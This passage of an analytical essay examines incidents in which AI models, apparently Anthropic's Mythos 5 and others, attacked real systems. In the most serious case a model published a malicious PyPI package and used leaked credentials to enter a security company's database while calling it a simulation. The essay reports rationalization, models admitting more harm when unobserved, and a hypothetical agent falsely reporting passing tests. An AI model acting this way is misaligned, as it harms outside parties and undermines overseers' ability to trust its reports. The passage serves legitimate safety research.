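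In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the online collection that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to get into a security company's live database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly concluded that the system was real after only 1% of its actions.

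To find out what drove the attacks, the researchers reran the models from chosen points after editing what came before. The three models responded to different changes:

| Model | How it justified the attack | What changed its behavior in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It called the real internet a simulation and explained away signs that it wasn't. | Strong hints that the target was real had no clear effect. A line stating that the host was live on the public internet ended the original plan. |
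| Internal research model | It ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet. | It stopped in 5.5% of reruns. With a statement in its reasoning that the situation was real, it always stopped. |
| Opus 4.7 | It recognized a real company but assumed the exercise included it. | Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it go ahead much less often. |

Multiple realizability is a practical problem here because a remedy for one model might do little for another, even though all three attacked systems that belonged to strangers. For example, better evidence that the target was real would probably not have helped with Opus 4.7, which already thought it was real.

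The researchers established these differences mainly by changing the models' inputs and observing their behavior. Such reruns are behavioral evidence, but they also provide information about mechanism, as deleting the summary line did. In one rerun, the researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of cases in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the exercise about 45% of the time. So whatever produced its statements about whether the target was real had little control over its actions.

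The research model's 5.5% figure is harder to interpret. It comes from reruns of up to ten actions, starting from the point where the model had originally recognized a real company and stopped. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if it reasoned the same way each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

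In all three incidents, a reminder had less effect the longer the model had been pursuing a course of action. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it had read was a user message restating the limits of the task. The rate fell to 55% when the model had worked for one turn after the message, and to 40% after three turns. A developer who tested only reminders the model had just read would greatly overestimate how well it respects such limits during a long job.

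### What looking inside the models added

Rerunning Mythos 5 could not show whether it knew, in some sense, that its targets were real, so Anthropic investigated with two interpretability tools, NLAs and the template lens. The template lens measures how similar an activation is to the average activation before a given word.

When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens picked up words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. NLAs showed signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model had referred to a simulation. In both analyses, the model did not express this doubt in the text it wrote.

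Anthropic also applied NLAs to the model's answers to questions about its actions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described those actions as harmless, the explanations consistently mentioned rationalization. One read "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued the task, so the explanation may only describe the text.

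The evidence for the research model has a better control. NLAs indicated rationalization in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on anyway. The researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But a signal this rare could easily be missing from a small control group by chance. If it were equally common in both groups, 15 control answers would include none of it 48% of the time.

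Anthropic therefore says only that the internal evidence "weakly" suggests a mismatch between what the models wrote and what they represented. Its main conclusions, that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in a biased way, do not depend on the internal evidence. A behavioral experiment also suggested a mismatch. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when told that its operators would not read them.

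Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less confident in reruns and interpretability. But written reasoning is good evidence of why a model acted only if the model can identify the reason and reports it faithfully, and the investigation cast doubt on that. The comparisons between reruns seem to support the conclusion about bias better than anything the models wrote about themselves.

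### From known acts to untested situations

These assessments use evidence from a model's internals to explain particular acts, to detect thoughts that the model didn't write down, or to judge whether a test was realistic. None of them appears to argue that a value will hold in untested situations because the model uses the same internal feature there.

In its report on the incidents, Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That difference makes the prediction plausible for attacks on strangers' computers, but it is less reassuring about the tendency to persist. A coding agent that has worked for ten hours to get 40 tests to pass has also built up momentum, and it might report success when three tests still fail, which would be the equivalent of ignoring a reminder.

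For internal evidence, researchers could look for a direction in Mythos 5's activations that separates the reruns in which it heeded the reminder from those in which it didn't. They could then subtract that direction during long coding jobs. If the agent's reports became more honest, the same mechanism would probably be at work in both settings, and Anthropic would have a reason to worry about ordinary use.

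For now, Anthropic relies on new behavioral tests. It built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world. It also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. More alignment training reduced the bias on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, which is behavioral evidence that the improvement carries over to at least that test.

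OpenAI and Google also publish system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares some of them with five of Anthropic's, but it assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not which kind of evidence supports each conclusion. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is about what outsiders can learn from a model's text, not from its activations.

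OpenAI's research on the "toxic persona" feature comes closer to the missing argument. This one feature contributed to misbehavior on many subjects, and in some cases it became more active before the main behavioral test detected anything. But the research was not an assessment of a model for release, and the researchers used the feature as a warning of harm. Using an honesty feature as evidence that a model is trustworthy would be harder, because they would also have to show that nothing else in the network overrides it.

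### Why two interpretability teams changed course

If researchers could describe everything a network does, they could check for such overrides. Anthropic's interpretability team worked toward this for years by trying to break models down into understandable components. In December 2026, Lindsey, a member of the team, said the team was now prioritizing research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

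Developers have two reasons to use a model's internals to detect and explain particular acts. First, reading a model's output is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the reasoning that matters may happen only in the activations. Second, developers increasingly need to investigate incidents, and they often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

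Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which have checkable results and stand in for the real goal. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

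Nanda's doubts go beyond the disappointing work on sparse autoencoders. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, writes that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, no developer will be able to rule out every counteracting mechanism, so a shared honesty feature will remain partial evidence at best.

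Anthropic still treats how models behave in untested situations as an open question. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team plans basic research on how models generalize, partly to help developers predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

Lindsey's observation should make a developer less confident at the outset that a trained value will carry over, but it doesn't explain why so much training stays narrow. Suppose a developer trains a model to be more honest in chats, and the coding agent's reports don't improve. The training may have strengthened a feature that the coding agent doesn't use, or a shared feature that the agent's later layers don't use when it writes a report. Measuring the chat's honesty feature in the coding agent before and after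 training would help distinguish these cases. If the feature became more active but the reports stayed the same, the developer should examine how the later layers use it.

Predicting where training has made a model more honest would also make a good proxy task. Before testing the trained model in twenty other contexts, researchers could use its internals to predict in which ones it had become more honest, and compare their predictions with those of someone who had seen only the model's answers. Liu and colleagues made a roughly similar comparison in their study of 49 trained values, and the activations improved the predictions only modestly.
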